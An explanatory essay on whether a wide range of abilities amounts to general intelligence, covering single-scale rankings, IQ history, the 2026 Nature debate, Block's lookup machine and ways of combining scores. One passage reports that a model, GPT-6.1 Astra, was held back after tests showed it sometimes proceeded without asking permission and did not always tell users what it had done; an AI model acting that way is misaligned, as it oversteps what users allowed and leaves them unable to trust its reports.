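# Is a Wide Range of Abilities General Intelligence? Single-Axis Accounts and the Evidence

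## The claim that a wide range of abilities is general intelligence

ChatGPT, a program from the American company OpenAI, drafts letters, translates them, writes computer code and explains that code to beginners. It runs on a large language model, a network of adjustable numbers that engineers train on a huge body of text to predict the next word. The same network does all of these tasks, and it will attempt nearly anything that a person can put into words. A common view is that this range shows general intelligence, because general intelligence is just the ability to do many kinds of things well enough. This view has serious defenders and critics, but they are often arguing about different claims.

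People use ChatGPT for a wide range of tasks. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of them. National Review reports from the same study that about two-thirds of the writing requests are to alter text that the user supplies, about a tenth of all messages are requests for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% concern programming. These figures show what people ask ChatGPT to do, but they don't measure how well it does it.

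Judging quality requires test scores. GPT-6 Astra has been OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* advertises it with the line "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." The scores that AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects from OpenAI are more mixed than that line suggests. Astra got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, concludes that the model comes close to people or beats them where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still fails often where the process is long and the goal vague. That seems a fair reading of these scores, but percentages from different tests don't share a unit, so the gap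 between 97.6 and 41.4 doesn't measure anything by itself.

### Breadth, depth and three easily confused qualities

*Breadth* is the number and variety of kinds of task that a system can do. *Depth* is how well it performs within one kind. A pocket calculator has great depth in arithmetic and almost no breadth. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts the calculator with the first large language models, which were barely coherent but would attempt any task. Google DeepMind's scheme for grading AI systems makes the same distinction, scoring generality and performance independently.

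The breadth of a system's abilities is hard to count because the total depends on how we divide up tasks. If editing an email is a different kind of task from writing one, ChatGPT has one more ability than if they are the same kind, though the program is identical either way. The names of tests can also affect the count. *Research Community Perspectives* (2025), a survey of how researchers think about the word "intelligence", revisits the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 criticism of "wishful mnemonics", labels such as "understanding" that programmers attach to a piece of software in the hope that it will live up to them. Similarly, people may add reasoning to a system's list of abilities because it did well on a benchmark with "reasoning" in its title.

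*Fluency* has two meanings. In discussions of language, it means producing well-formed, relevant output with ease. In creativity testing, it means the number of ideas a person produces. For example, a tester might count how many uses for a brick someone can list in two minutes. Twenty dull uses would score higher than five brilliant ones, so testers usually score originality separately. A language model is very fluent in both senses, since it writes clean sentences and can list five hundred uses for a brick, but this is little evidence that any of those uses is good.

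*Recombination* is making something new by joining known parts in an unfamiliar arrangement. A recipe for borscht written as a tenancy agreement is probably new, though all its parts are old. Critics of language models often say that this is all the models do. Johnson, writing for the University of California about a 2026 dispute in the journal *Nature*, gives the usual version of this criticism, that the models "merely recombine patterns" from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. The criticism depends on the word "merely", since a good deal of human invention also looks like recombination. The question is how far a system can depart from familiar arrangements before the results stop working.

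An answer is *plausible* if it looks right to a reader, whether or not it is right. At the end of September 2026 OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that, according to the company's head of safety systems, the model sometimes continued without asking permission in tests and did not always properly tell the user what it had done. A report of finished work can be plausible and false, and someone who did not watch the work has little else to go on. Plausible answers also make it hard to judge how many subjects a program knows. A tax lawyer who tries a chatbot on ten subjects can check the answer about tax, but she is judging the other nine by how they read, so if she concludes that the program knows all ten, she is relying mostly on how well it writes.

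### Ranking, constitution and evidence

The debate over range contains at least three separate claims.

The *ranking claim*, or single-axis account, is that all minds, whether human, animal or artificial, have a place on one scale from less intelligent to more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model and point out how much familiar talk depends on it. For example, predicting an "intelligence explosion" means plotting intelligence against time, which is possible only if intelligences can be ordered.

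The *constitutive claim* is that general intelligence is just having a wide range of abilities, as being a triangle is just having three straight sides. On this view, a system with that range of abilities needs nothing else to be generally intelligent.

The *evidential claim* is that a wide range of abilities is a good sign of general intelligence, which is something distinct from the range, perhaps a capacity to learn or to reason. Either could still occur without the other, just as fever is a good sign of infection but a patient can have either alone.

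One can hold any of these claims without the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the constitutive claim, or something close to it. They suggest that a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. They reject the ranking claim because, they argue, there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of weighting them into a single score would be arbitrary. Two systems might each be broader than the other in some respect, with no fact about which is more generally intelligent. They also don't need the evidential claim, since on their view the range of abilities is not a sign of some further, hidden property.

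Someone could also think that intelligence is efficiency of learning. Joscha Bach, a researcher whom Musser interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet, and imagines one that has read far less than people have and learns much better. Bach does not propose a ranking in that interview, but it is easy to build one on his standard by ordering systems by how much new skill they gain from a given amount of experience. This is a version of the ranking claim in which breadth has no role. A model that had a wide range of abilities only because its training set was huge could rank near the bottom, so a person who ranks systems this way may also doubt that range is good evidence of intelligence.

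Employers ordinarily accept the evidential claim by itself. They assume that a candidate who has done well in six unrelated jobs will probably pick up a seventh. They don't equate success in those jobs with intelligence, and they needn't believe that all applicants, let alone all minds, can be ranked on a single scale.

It is also possible to refuse the whole package. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told the magazine in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

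People rarely say which of the two claims they are making. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote with Peter Norvig in 2023 that artificial general intelligence had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. This could be the constitutive claim, that doing many things is what general intelligence means. It could equally be the evidential claim, that the untrained abilities are a sign that learning to predict words had required the models to acquire something broader. Agüera y Arcas's comments to Musser lean toward the second reading, since he explains the open-ended range by the special nature of the task, saying that predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. A critic who shows that a model fails at some simple chore has not answered either claim until it is clear which one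 is meant.

Astra's scores show why the distinction matters. The low score on office workflows is a problem for the ranking claim, because whether Astra ranks above or below a competent office manager who cannot do advanced mathematics depends on how much weight each ability gets. The score does little to weaken the constitutive claim, which requires a wide range of abilities but not a perfect one. How much it weakens the evidential claim depends on why Astra failed. The failures matter a lot if Astra cannot cope when nobody has spelled out the goal, but little if it only lacked some piece of software.

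### Where the single scale came from

The scale entered psychology by way of schools. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a series of short tasks of rising difficulty, such as repeating digits and defining words, to find the French schoolchildren who needed extra help. A later version expressed the result as a mental age, and in 1912 the psychologist William Stern proposed dividing it by the child's real age. With a factor of 100 for convenience, this became the intelligence quotient:

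$$\text{IQ} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{chronological age}}$$

On early IQ tests, a ten-year-old who managed the tasks of a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. (Modern tests compare people with others of their own age instead.) The tests combined results from varied tasks into a single score. Charles Spearman had argued in 1904 that a single general factor lay behind scores on quite different tests, so the combined score could be interpreted as a measure of that factor.

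None of this automatically applies to machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, and they think this obviously does not establish human-level general intelligence. Doing well on such puzzles may go along with wider capacities in people, but that would be a discovery about only one species.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the parts of a scale that writers on AI built for themselves. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and reasoned that it could design still better machines. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the systems of the time as "narrow AI", good at one specific function, and expected them to become steadily less narrow. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a path along which a single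 machine rises from below the human baseline to that baseline, then to the level of all humanity combined, and then far beyond it. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The usual summary has three successive stages: narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, and superintelligence.

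The sequence from narrow to general to superintelligent combines two quantities, breadth and depth of ability. A system becomes general by gaining breadth, then superintelligent by gaining depth across the abilities it already has. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is still at the lowest stage because it could do nothing but play chess. Musser calls the level of intelligence a second dimension, independent of generality. With two dimensions, there is no reason why a system has to pass through the stages in order, or through the middle one at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrow the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant" system, which has no place in the sequence because it is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others.

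The middle stage is also hard to define. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI when it was a fringe subject, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". People also move that point. For example, they regarded mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect until a machine achieved it.

### What "AGI" means in 2026

On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra had just set a record on the ARC Prize foundation's test of unfamiliar puzzles, but the foundation said on launch day that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shortly before called the term extremely vague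 and, by 吴's account, came close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing.

Existing definitions of AGI disagree. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition requires breadth ("most" work), but it also requires superiority to humans and the ability to act unsupervised, and it leaves out anything that nobody pays for. Google DeepMind's definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks and doesn't mention autonomy or money. Agüera y Arcas places the threshold at language itself. Musser concludes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

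Infobae distinguishes three things people mean by AGI: a system that carries out well-specified tasks under human supervision, one that can be left to work alone, and one that surpasses everyone. People who say that AI has reached the human level nearly always mean the supervised system, while people who deny it mean something more, so the two sides could agree on every published test score and still disagree about AGI.

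The term for the top of the scale is now used even more loosely. On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises the statute behind the order, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. On its face, that would include a program that suggests films. The next day, California's governor signed an order that keeps the old name for state agencies.

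In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) reported that researchers were arguing over whether AGI "means anything coherent at all". They still are, so it is safer to test the ranking, constitutive and evidential claims directly than to ask whether a system is AGI.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Conceptual argument can show whether the constitutive claim makes sense, and the mathematics of combining scores can show when a ranking stays the same after the weights change. Correlational studies of people and language models can show whether abilities rise and fall together, but not why. Patients and models that have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it can show that the first doesn't guarantee the second. Experiments with unfamiliar tasks and new ideas test whether a system's range extends beyond what it has already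 encountered, and observations of real work test whether a high score predicts anything useful outside the test.

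## Arguments for and against inferring intelligence from range

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a short article by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, who between them work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that current large language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their argument has roughly five steps:

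1. A system is generally intelligent if it has enough breadth and enough depth in the kinds of thinking that people do.
2. No exact threshold exists, but there are clear cases. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and fairness requires the same standard for machines.
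4. Current models meet that standard, and in some ways exceed what we ask of individual people.
5. So current models have general intelligence.

The first two steps come close to the constitutive claim, that general intelligence is just a wide range of abilities. Someone who accepts only the evidential claim, that a wide range is a good sign of general intelligence, could also accept the third and fourth steps.

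### Clear cases and missing abilities

Arguing from clear cases is reasonable when nobody can say where a line falls. We can tell that some men are bald without knowing how few hairs a man must have to count as bald. But a person and a calculator differ in nearly every way. The person has more breadth, and she also remembers last week, learns new jobs and decides what to do in the morning. Comparing the two can't show which of the differences makes her generally intelligent, and the argument Chen and colleagues make works only if it is breadth and depth.

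They also assume that people have general intelligence, and think Alan Turing would have assumed so too. They set aside Gopnik's view that nothing has it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is not convinced that Turing would have agreed. Turing defined universality exactly for computation. A universal machine can do whatever any other computing machine can do, once it has a description of that machine. It isn't clear that he would have applied the idea to intelligence.

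The same gap affects a comparison in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. The essay likens language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. An engineer could confirm from ENIAC's design that it could follow instructions with loops and conditions. No comparable inspection shows that a language model can do every cognitive task, so people have to discover its range one task at a time.

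Johnson lists four things that Chen and colleagues say they don't require for general intelligence. The system need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes, or master every subject, since nobody does. It also need not work the way a human brain does or surpass people, which would be superintelligence.

They answer several other objections with examples of a person or an imaginary being that has the supposed defect but is still intelligent. They compare the things models make up to people's false memories. In response to the objection that models have no body, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They liken models, which don't set their own goals, to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. On the objection that models need far more data than children do, they argue that a chess master who took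 ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

Each comparison shows at most that one missing ability does not rule out general intelligence. It doesn't follow that a system could lack all of these abilities at once and still be generally intelligent, just as the fact that people can survive the loss of either lung doesn't mean they can survive the loss of both.

Two other commenters at Daily Nous think the article shifts its standard. Daniel Story notes that it starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then treats it as a human-centred bias to ask for the tasks that involve a body. He says a disembodied alien might be intelligent without meeting that definition. Will Conner similarly objects that the article moves between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires carrying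 knowledge from one domain to another, forming new goals when the situation changes, and adapting in pursuit of them. Comparing a model to the Oracle doesn't answer this, since the Oracle might lack general intelligence too. Conner adds that none of this shows that the models lack general intelligence.

### Three levels of evidence and the charge of recombination

For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first, the Turing test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The second level is expert performance: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman performance, requires revolutionary discoveries.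 Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is too much to ask because hardly any people reach it.

The first level, passing for human, is weak evidence of intelligence. If a program passes for human more often than humans do, the test is probably measuring how well it matches judges' expectations of how a person sounds. The second level, which includes solving olympiad problems, is stronger evidence because graders check the answers, and a wrong proof should lose marks even if it reads well.

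But the levels are based on experience with people. Someone who can solve PhD-level problems can nearly always hold a conversation and do routine office work, so we can infer a good deal about a person's other abilities from a high result. Astra's scores on mathematics and office workflows suggest that machines need not follow this order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence with such an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and mistakes "strange intelligence". If models are strange in this way, we can infer less from a model's success at the second level than from a student's.

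Chen and colleagues also use performance to answer the charge that models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine and so must fail on new problems. They point out, in Vannacci's summary in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, that current models solve new mathematical problems. Either the models do more than recombine, then, or recombination can achieve more than the critics thought. A critic who now asks for a revolutionary discovery instead is applying the third-level standard, which most people would also fail to meet.

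Critics usually state the charge as a claim about what must happen, and this is a good answer to that version. It doesn't answer the more modest claim that models do worse as problems become less like their training data, and that their performance drops faster than people's. That could be true even of a model that solves many new problems.

### Task success, flexibility and pigeons

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and then published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they first accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining "artificial general intelligence". The term originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, they say, which is more than success on a set list of tests. For the original meaning, they cite a 2007 definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an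 agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues may well be right about the history. But Legg and Hutter's definition concerns only what an agent achieves, not how. This is hard to reconcile with the argument elsewhere in the reply that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. On the 2007 definition, a system that really did achieve goals in enough different environments would be intelligent whatever was going on inside it.

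*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, raises a different objection to wording. It argues that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of science-fiction androids, and that "human-level intelligence" is itself a loose collection of related abilities. It therefore answers their title question yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right, but these abilities may depend on one another, and if they do, finding some of them is good evidence of the rest.

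Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly object that success on tasks is not the same as flexibility. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills and leave out the context in which people use them. Developers also train models on the benchmarks themselves, or on made-up data that closely resembles them. The reply's best evidence is probably the recent medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the material. If a model can answer a medical question without the information a doctor would need, it's getting the answer some other way, and its score doesn't measure the skill the test is meant to measure.

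Results from later in 2026 have weakened some of the other evidence. The reply relies on two studies from 2023 to show that the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. Those studies don't cover Astra, whose result on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that it can operate a computer for many purposes. The general claim that high scores are often poor evidence of how a system will handle new situations is also harder to maintain now that Astra has set a record on the ARC Prize foundation's unfamiliar puzzles. The reply already conceded that models had solved some open problems in mathematics, and they have since solved more.

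The complaint about reliability has held up better, given Astra's poor score on office workflows and GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to go ahead without permission.

The reply's economic figures are harder to interpret. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Events in 2026 could not refute a ten-year forecast. The reply also cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns from AI. Chen and colleagues would answer that profitability is not part of intelligence. That objection is reasonable, since a badly run firm can lose money even if its employees are very clever.

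The last part of the reply discusses a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that this shows abstraction or flexible reasoning. They argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, and add that language models often agree with people about which news sources are reliable but judge them by different criteria.

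The principle is correct, but the pigeons are a weak example of it because they had learned only one task, while Chen and colleagues argue from success at a great many. Success at one discrimination could have dozens of explanations. Success at many unrelated tasks, such as summarising a contract and writing a sonnet, would be much harder to explain without intelligence. It also isn't clear that the pigeons lacked abstraction, since Herrnstein and Loveland called their paper "Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon". To defeat the argument from range, a critic needs to describe a process that could produce every sort of intelligent behaviour without any intelligence.

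### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considers psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

His example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers first choose a maximum length, say an hour. They then list every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. The list is finite because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the reply that comes next in it. It does the same after each later remark, using a stored conversation that begins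 with the whole exchange so far.

For an hour, this machine can discuss grief, tax law or how to make borscht as well as its programmers could, and its answers can be correct as well as plausible. But it never works anything out. The programmers did all the thinking when they chose the replies, and Block says the machine itself has the intelligence of a toaster.

If Block is right, general intelligence cannot consist in a range of behaviour, because his machine has the range without the intelligence. This threatens the constitutive claim if "abilities" just means sensible outputs. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument in *Nature* to functionalism, roughly the theory that something is a mind because of what it does. But many functionalists include what happens between input and output, such as how beliefs combine with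 desires to produce a choice. They can agree with Block, since nothing inside his machine plays the role of a belief or a desire.

Someone could also agree that the machine is unintelligent, but attribute this to its conversation rather than its processing. On this view, the machine only repeats what other people gave it to say, like a suitor reciting love poetry that a friend whispers to him. However, a judge couldn't tell this from the transcript, so we still couldn't infer that a system is intelligent from what it says.

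### How large the table would have to be

The usual objection to Block is that no such machine could exist. Suppose that the judge has only a thousand possible remarks to choose from at each turn. The machine needs a reply for every course that the conversation could have taken, so for the *n*th turn alone it needs

$$1000^{n} = 10^{3n}$$

stored replies. By the 27th turn that is $10^{81}$, which is more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms that physicists estimate the observable universe contains.

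The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who uses the stored table on Daily Nous to argue against Chen and colleagues, calls this true but beside the point, because his argument is about what intelligence is. If something unintelligent could in principle produce the behaviour, then intelligence isn't the same thing as producing it, however big the device would have to be. A defender of the constitutive claim could also require the system to produce its range with a feasible amount of storage. But this concedes most of Block's point, because the new condition concerns how the system works.

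Size matters much more to the evidential claim. A language model with a trillion ($10^{12}$) adjustable numbers would need $10^{69}$ times as many to hold just one for each reply that Block's machine needs at that 27th turn. So when the model says something sensible that far into an unfamiliar conversation, it can't in general be looking up the whole exchange. It must be using regularities that many conversations share. A wide range of abilities in a system of ordinary size is therefore some evidence about how the system works inside.

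Showing that a system uses regularities instead of a stored table isn't enough to conclude that it is intelligent. A file compression program also uses regularities, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Maudlin goes too far the other way when he says that language models prove an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can fit inside the visible universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. There are many possible processes between a stored table and human thought, and ruling out the table leaves most of them.

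### Explaining the same behaviour in people and machines

The third step of the argument in *Nature* is strongest as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence if it were true. If a colleague gives good advice about contracts, fixes the printer and understands jokes, the best explanation is that she is intelligent, and we can accept it without a brain scan. Chen and colleagues want us to reason the same way about machines.

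Maudlin accepts this kind of inference but insists that it take account of everything we know. He imagines judging at a glance whether an item in a grocery shop was grown or manufactured. A glance is normally enough, but it wouldn't be if you learned that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit, and that some of these might be on the shelf.

A standard formula from probability theory makes the point more exact. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and $R$ the range of good behaviour that we observe. Then

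$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(\text{not } G \mid R)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid \text{not } G)}$$

The first fraction on the right gives the odds of general intelligence before we see any behaviour. The second compares how likely the behaviour is with general intelligence and without it. Suppose we start at even odds for both a person and a model, and that a generally intelligent system would show the range 90% of the time. If a person without general intelligence would show it only 0.1% of the time, the odds become 900 to 1. If a model without general intelligence would show it 30% of the time, because it has trained on so much human writing, the odds become only 3 to 1.

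These numbers are invented, but the difference they illustrate is real. The same behaviour can be strong evidence of general intelligence in a person and weak evidence of it in a machine, so someone who treats the two differently is not necessarily prejudiced. The behaviour is still some evidence of general intelligence in the machine, unless it would be just as likely without it.

Vannacci (2026) makes a stronger objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He points out that we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know that language models work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so we need not suppose that they understand anything. On this view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require showing that a system's known mechanism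 could not fully account for its behaviour.

Every machine works by some mechanism, so any machine we understood well enough would fail this test. People would fail it too if neuroscience were complete. Vannacci can reply that we formed the concept of intelligence from human beings, so they don't need to qualify for it. But that gives no reason to deny that a machine is intelligent if it does the same kind of thing by a mechanism we happen to know.

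The fact that a model predicts the next token also doesn't settle what sort of processing it uses to do so. The best way to predict the last line of a proof, for example, may be to work out the proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, so the question remains open.

### Adding conditions to range

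Some philosophers think that no amount of range would be enough for intelligence. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, set three conditions on intelligence. *Generativity* is making new categories or rules and showing why they organise experience better than the old ones. *Coordination* is reconciling ideas that conflict and giving reasons for the result. *Sustaining* is keeping one's commitments over time, or being able to explain why they changed. They call these conditions "depth", a different sense of the word from skill within one kind of task. They argue that breadth counts as intelligence only if it grows out of all three.

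They illustrate this with an oracle in an infinite library, which can instantly find the book that correctly answers any question. The oracle closely resembles Block's machine, and they deny that it is intelligent because it creates nothing. They contrast it with a child who proposes that hitting the wall with the ball should count for two points, gets the other players to agree, and helps keep the game going as its rules change.

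It is unclear how new something has to be to satisfy the first condition. Wang and Ji also give the examples of Newton's concept of force and Einstein's curved spacetime. Almost everybody fails if that is the standard, but if the two-point rule is enough, a language model can pass, since it can easily invent a rule for a ball game and argue for it. Wang and Ji might say that the model is only rearranging rules it has read about, but the child has presumably also seen games in which some shots count double.

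Wang and Ji's second condition is that a speaker should stand by her reasons or say why she has given them up. They say models reproduce the form of reasoning but give way or contradict themselves under pressure. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers a related complaint, that models cannot explain their own answers. It argues that a person explaining her answer justifies it in terms of the subject, since she has no access to what her neurons did, and that a model can do the same. This reply works against anyone who expects an explanation to trace the mechanism behind an answer, but it doesn't address Wang and Ji's condition. They suggest testing that condition over long conversations, but report no such test.

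The third condition would exclude some people. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares a model's failure to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and does not think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Wang and Ji say their account is falsifiable because a system that showed genuine understanding without meeting the conditions would refute it. But they use the conditions to decide what counts as genuine understanding, so it's hard to see how anyone could find such a system.

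Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, has a much longer list, with 23 conditions. Bakshi works at a law firm in New Delhi and draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Six of the conditions get a full discussion:

- Symbol grounding is a connection between words and the things they stand for, which nobody could get from a dictionary alone.
- Causal reasoning includes working out what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened if they had.
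- Embodiment is the contribution that having a body makes to thought.
- Cultural transmission is taking part in the process by which knowledge builds up over generations.
- Institutional intelligence is taking part in rule-governed bodies such as courts.
- Incentive compatibility involves dealing with others who have private information and aims of their own.

Bakshi argues that these conditions belong to different levels of description and do not reduce to one another, so no single advance can produce general intelligence. For instance, a system could connect every word to its object and still represent only which things occur together, not what happens when someone interferes with them.

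This shows that grounding and causal reasoning are different, but one advance might still improve both. A year at school improves both spelling and arithmetic, even though spelling doesn't reduce to arithmetic. It's also doubtful that all six are necessary for general intelligence, which Bakshi defines as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. A castaway who will never see a court or a market again seems to keep that capacity. Bakshi admits that the case for necessity is stronger for grounding and causal reasoning than for embodiment or social intelligence.

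One of Bakshi's five predictions is that progress on grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning. A rank correlation above 0.7 between scores on the two, across at least ten model families, would count against this prediction. But a high correlation wouldn't show that the two are one ability, because developers can improve separate abilities with the same extra training.

One of Bakshi's examples has also become less persuasive. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored about 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation then released a harder set, and the best entry in its 2025 competition scored only around 24%. Bakshi takes this to show that mastering one benchmark leaves the underlying gap open. The pattern repeated when a third version came out in March 2026 and the best model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But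 in September the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions. Because the gap narrowed this much in six months, it is weak evidence of a permanent barrier.

### Measuring generality without intelligence

It might be better to stop arguing about intelligence altogether. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) find three assumptions behind attempts to test models for intelligence: *generality*, that a system should do well at many tasks; *stability*, that some fixed set of tasks can represent its ability; and *realism*, that a real property, intelligence, underlies its performance. They propose keeping generality and dropping the other two.

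Dhar and colleagues defend this with a story about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for all three games and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and makes no progress, because the games make incompatible demands. The story shows that you can want a versatile robot without believing in athletic intelligence, but it can't show that the first engineer's approach works better. Dhar and colleagues chose each robot's outcome, and the games make the same incompatible demands on all three robots.

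Their mathematics is more useful. They first define generality as average performance:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ specifies how often each task comes up. Dhar and colleagues then point out that an average hides a great deal. One model might fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest ones, and they could still have the same average. So they also consider the curve $\psi_M(h)$, which gives the model's success rate at each level of difficulty $h$, and offer a second measure of generality:

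$$\Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}, \quad \text{where } S_M = \sqrt{\int_0^\infty \psi_M(h)\,(h - \bar{h}_M)^2 \, dh}$$

The term $\bar{h}_M$ is the average difficulty of the tasks, weighted by the model's success. When the successes are close together in difficulty, $S_M$ is small, which makes $\Gamma_M$ large. The idea is that a general system should succeed at all tasks up to some level of difficulty and fail at the harder ones.

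The formula can give a more capable model a much lower score for generality. Suppose that one model does every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another does every task up to difficulty 10. For the first, $S_M^2$ is $1/12$ and $\Gamma_M$ is about 3.5. For the second, $S_M^2$ is $1000/12$ and $\Gamma_M$ is about 0.11. We therefore need a separate measure of ability alongside $\Gamma_M$, and we can't replace $\Gamma_M$ with the average without making a decision about $Q$. Even if we stop using the word "intelligence", we still have to decide which tasks count and how much.

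### What argument cannot decide

How likely a particular model would be to show its range without general intelligence depends on how closely the tests resembled its training data and how quickly its performance drops as tasks become less familiar. Block could be sure that his machine was unintelligent because he had stipulated what was inside it. Nobody stipulated what is inside Astra, so finding out what its success amounts to requires experiments as well as argument.

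We also cannot learn by argument which abilities go together. If learning, planning and remembering nearly always accompany the abilities that tests measure, Chen and colleagues can reasonably infer the other abilities from a good sample. If some of these abilities often occur without the others, a model could do well at a thousand tasks and we would still know little about how it would do on the next one. Researchers can look for patterns in the scores of people and models, but what they find, and any ranking they base on it, will depend partly on how they combine the scores.

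## Combining many abilities into one number

Suppose two AI systems take the same three tests, in mathematics, translation and office work, each scored out of 100. System A scores 90, 40 and 20, and system B scores 60, 60 and 55. To say which is more intelligent overall, we have to combine each system's scores into a single number. The obvious way is to average them, which puts B ahead by 58.3 to 50.

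Averaging gives each test a third of the weight, though, and nothing in the scores requires that. If mathematics counts for 0.6 of the total and the other two tests for 0.2 each, A wins:

$$A: \; 0.6 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 20 = 66$$

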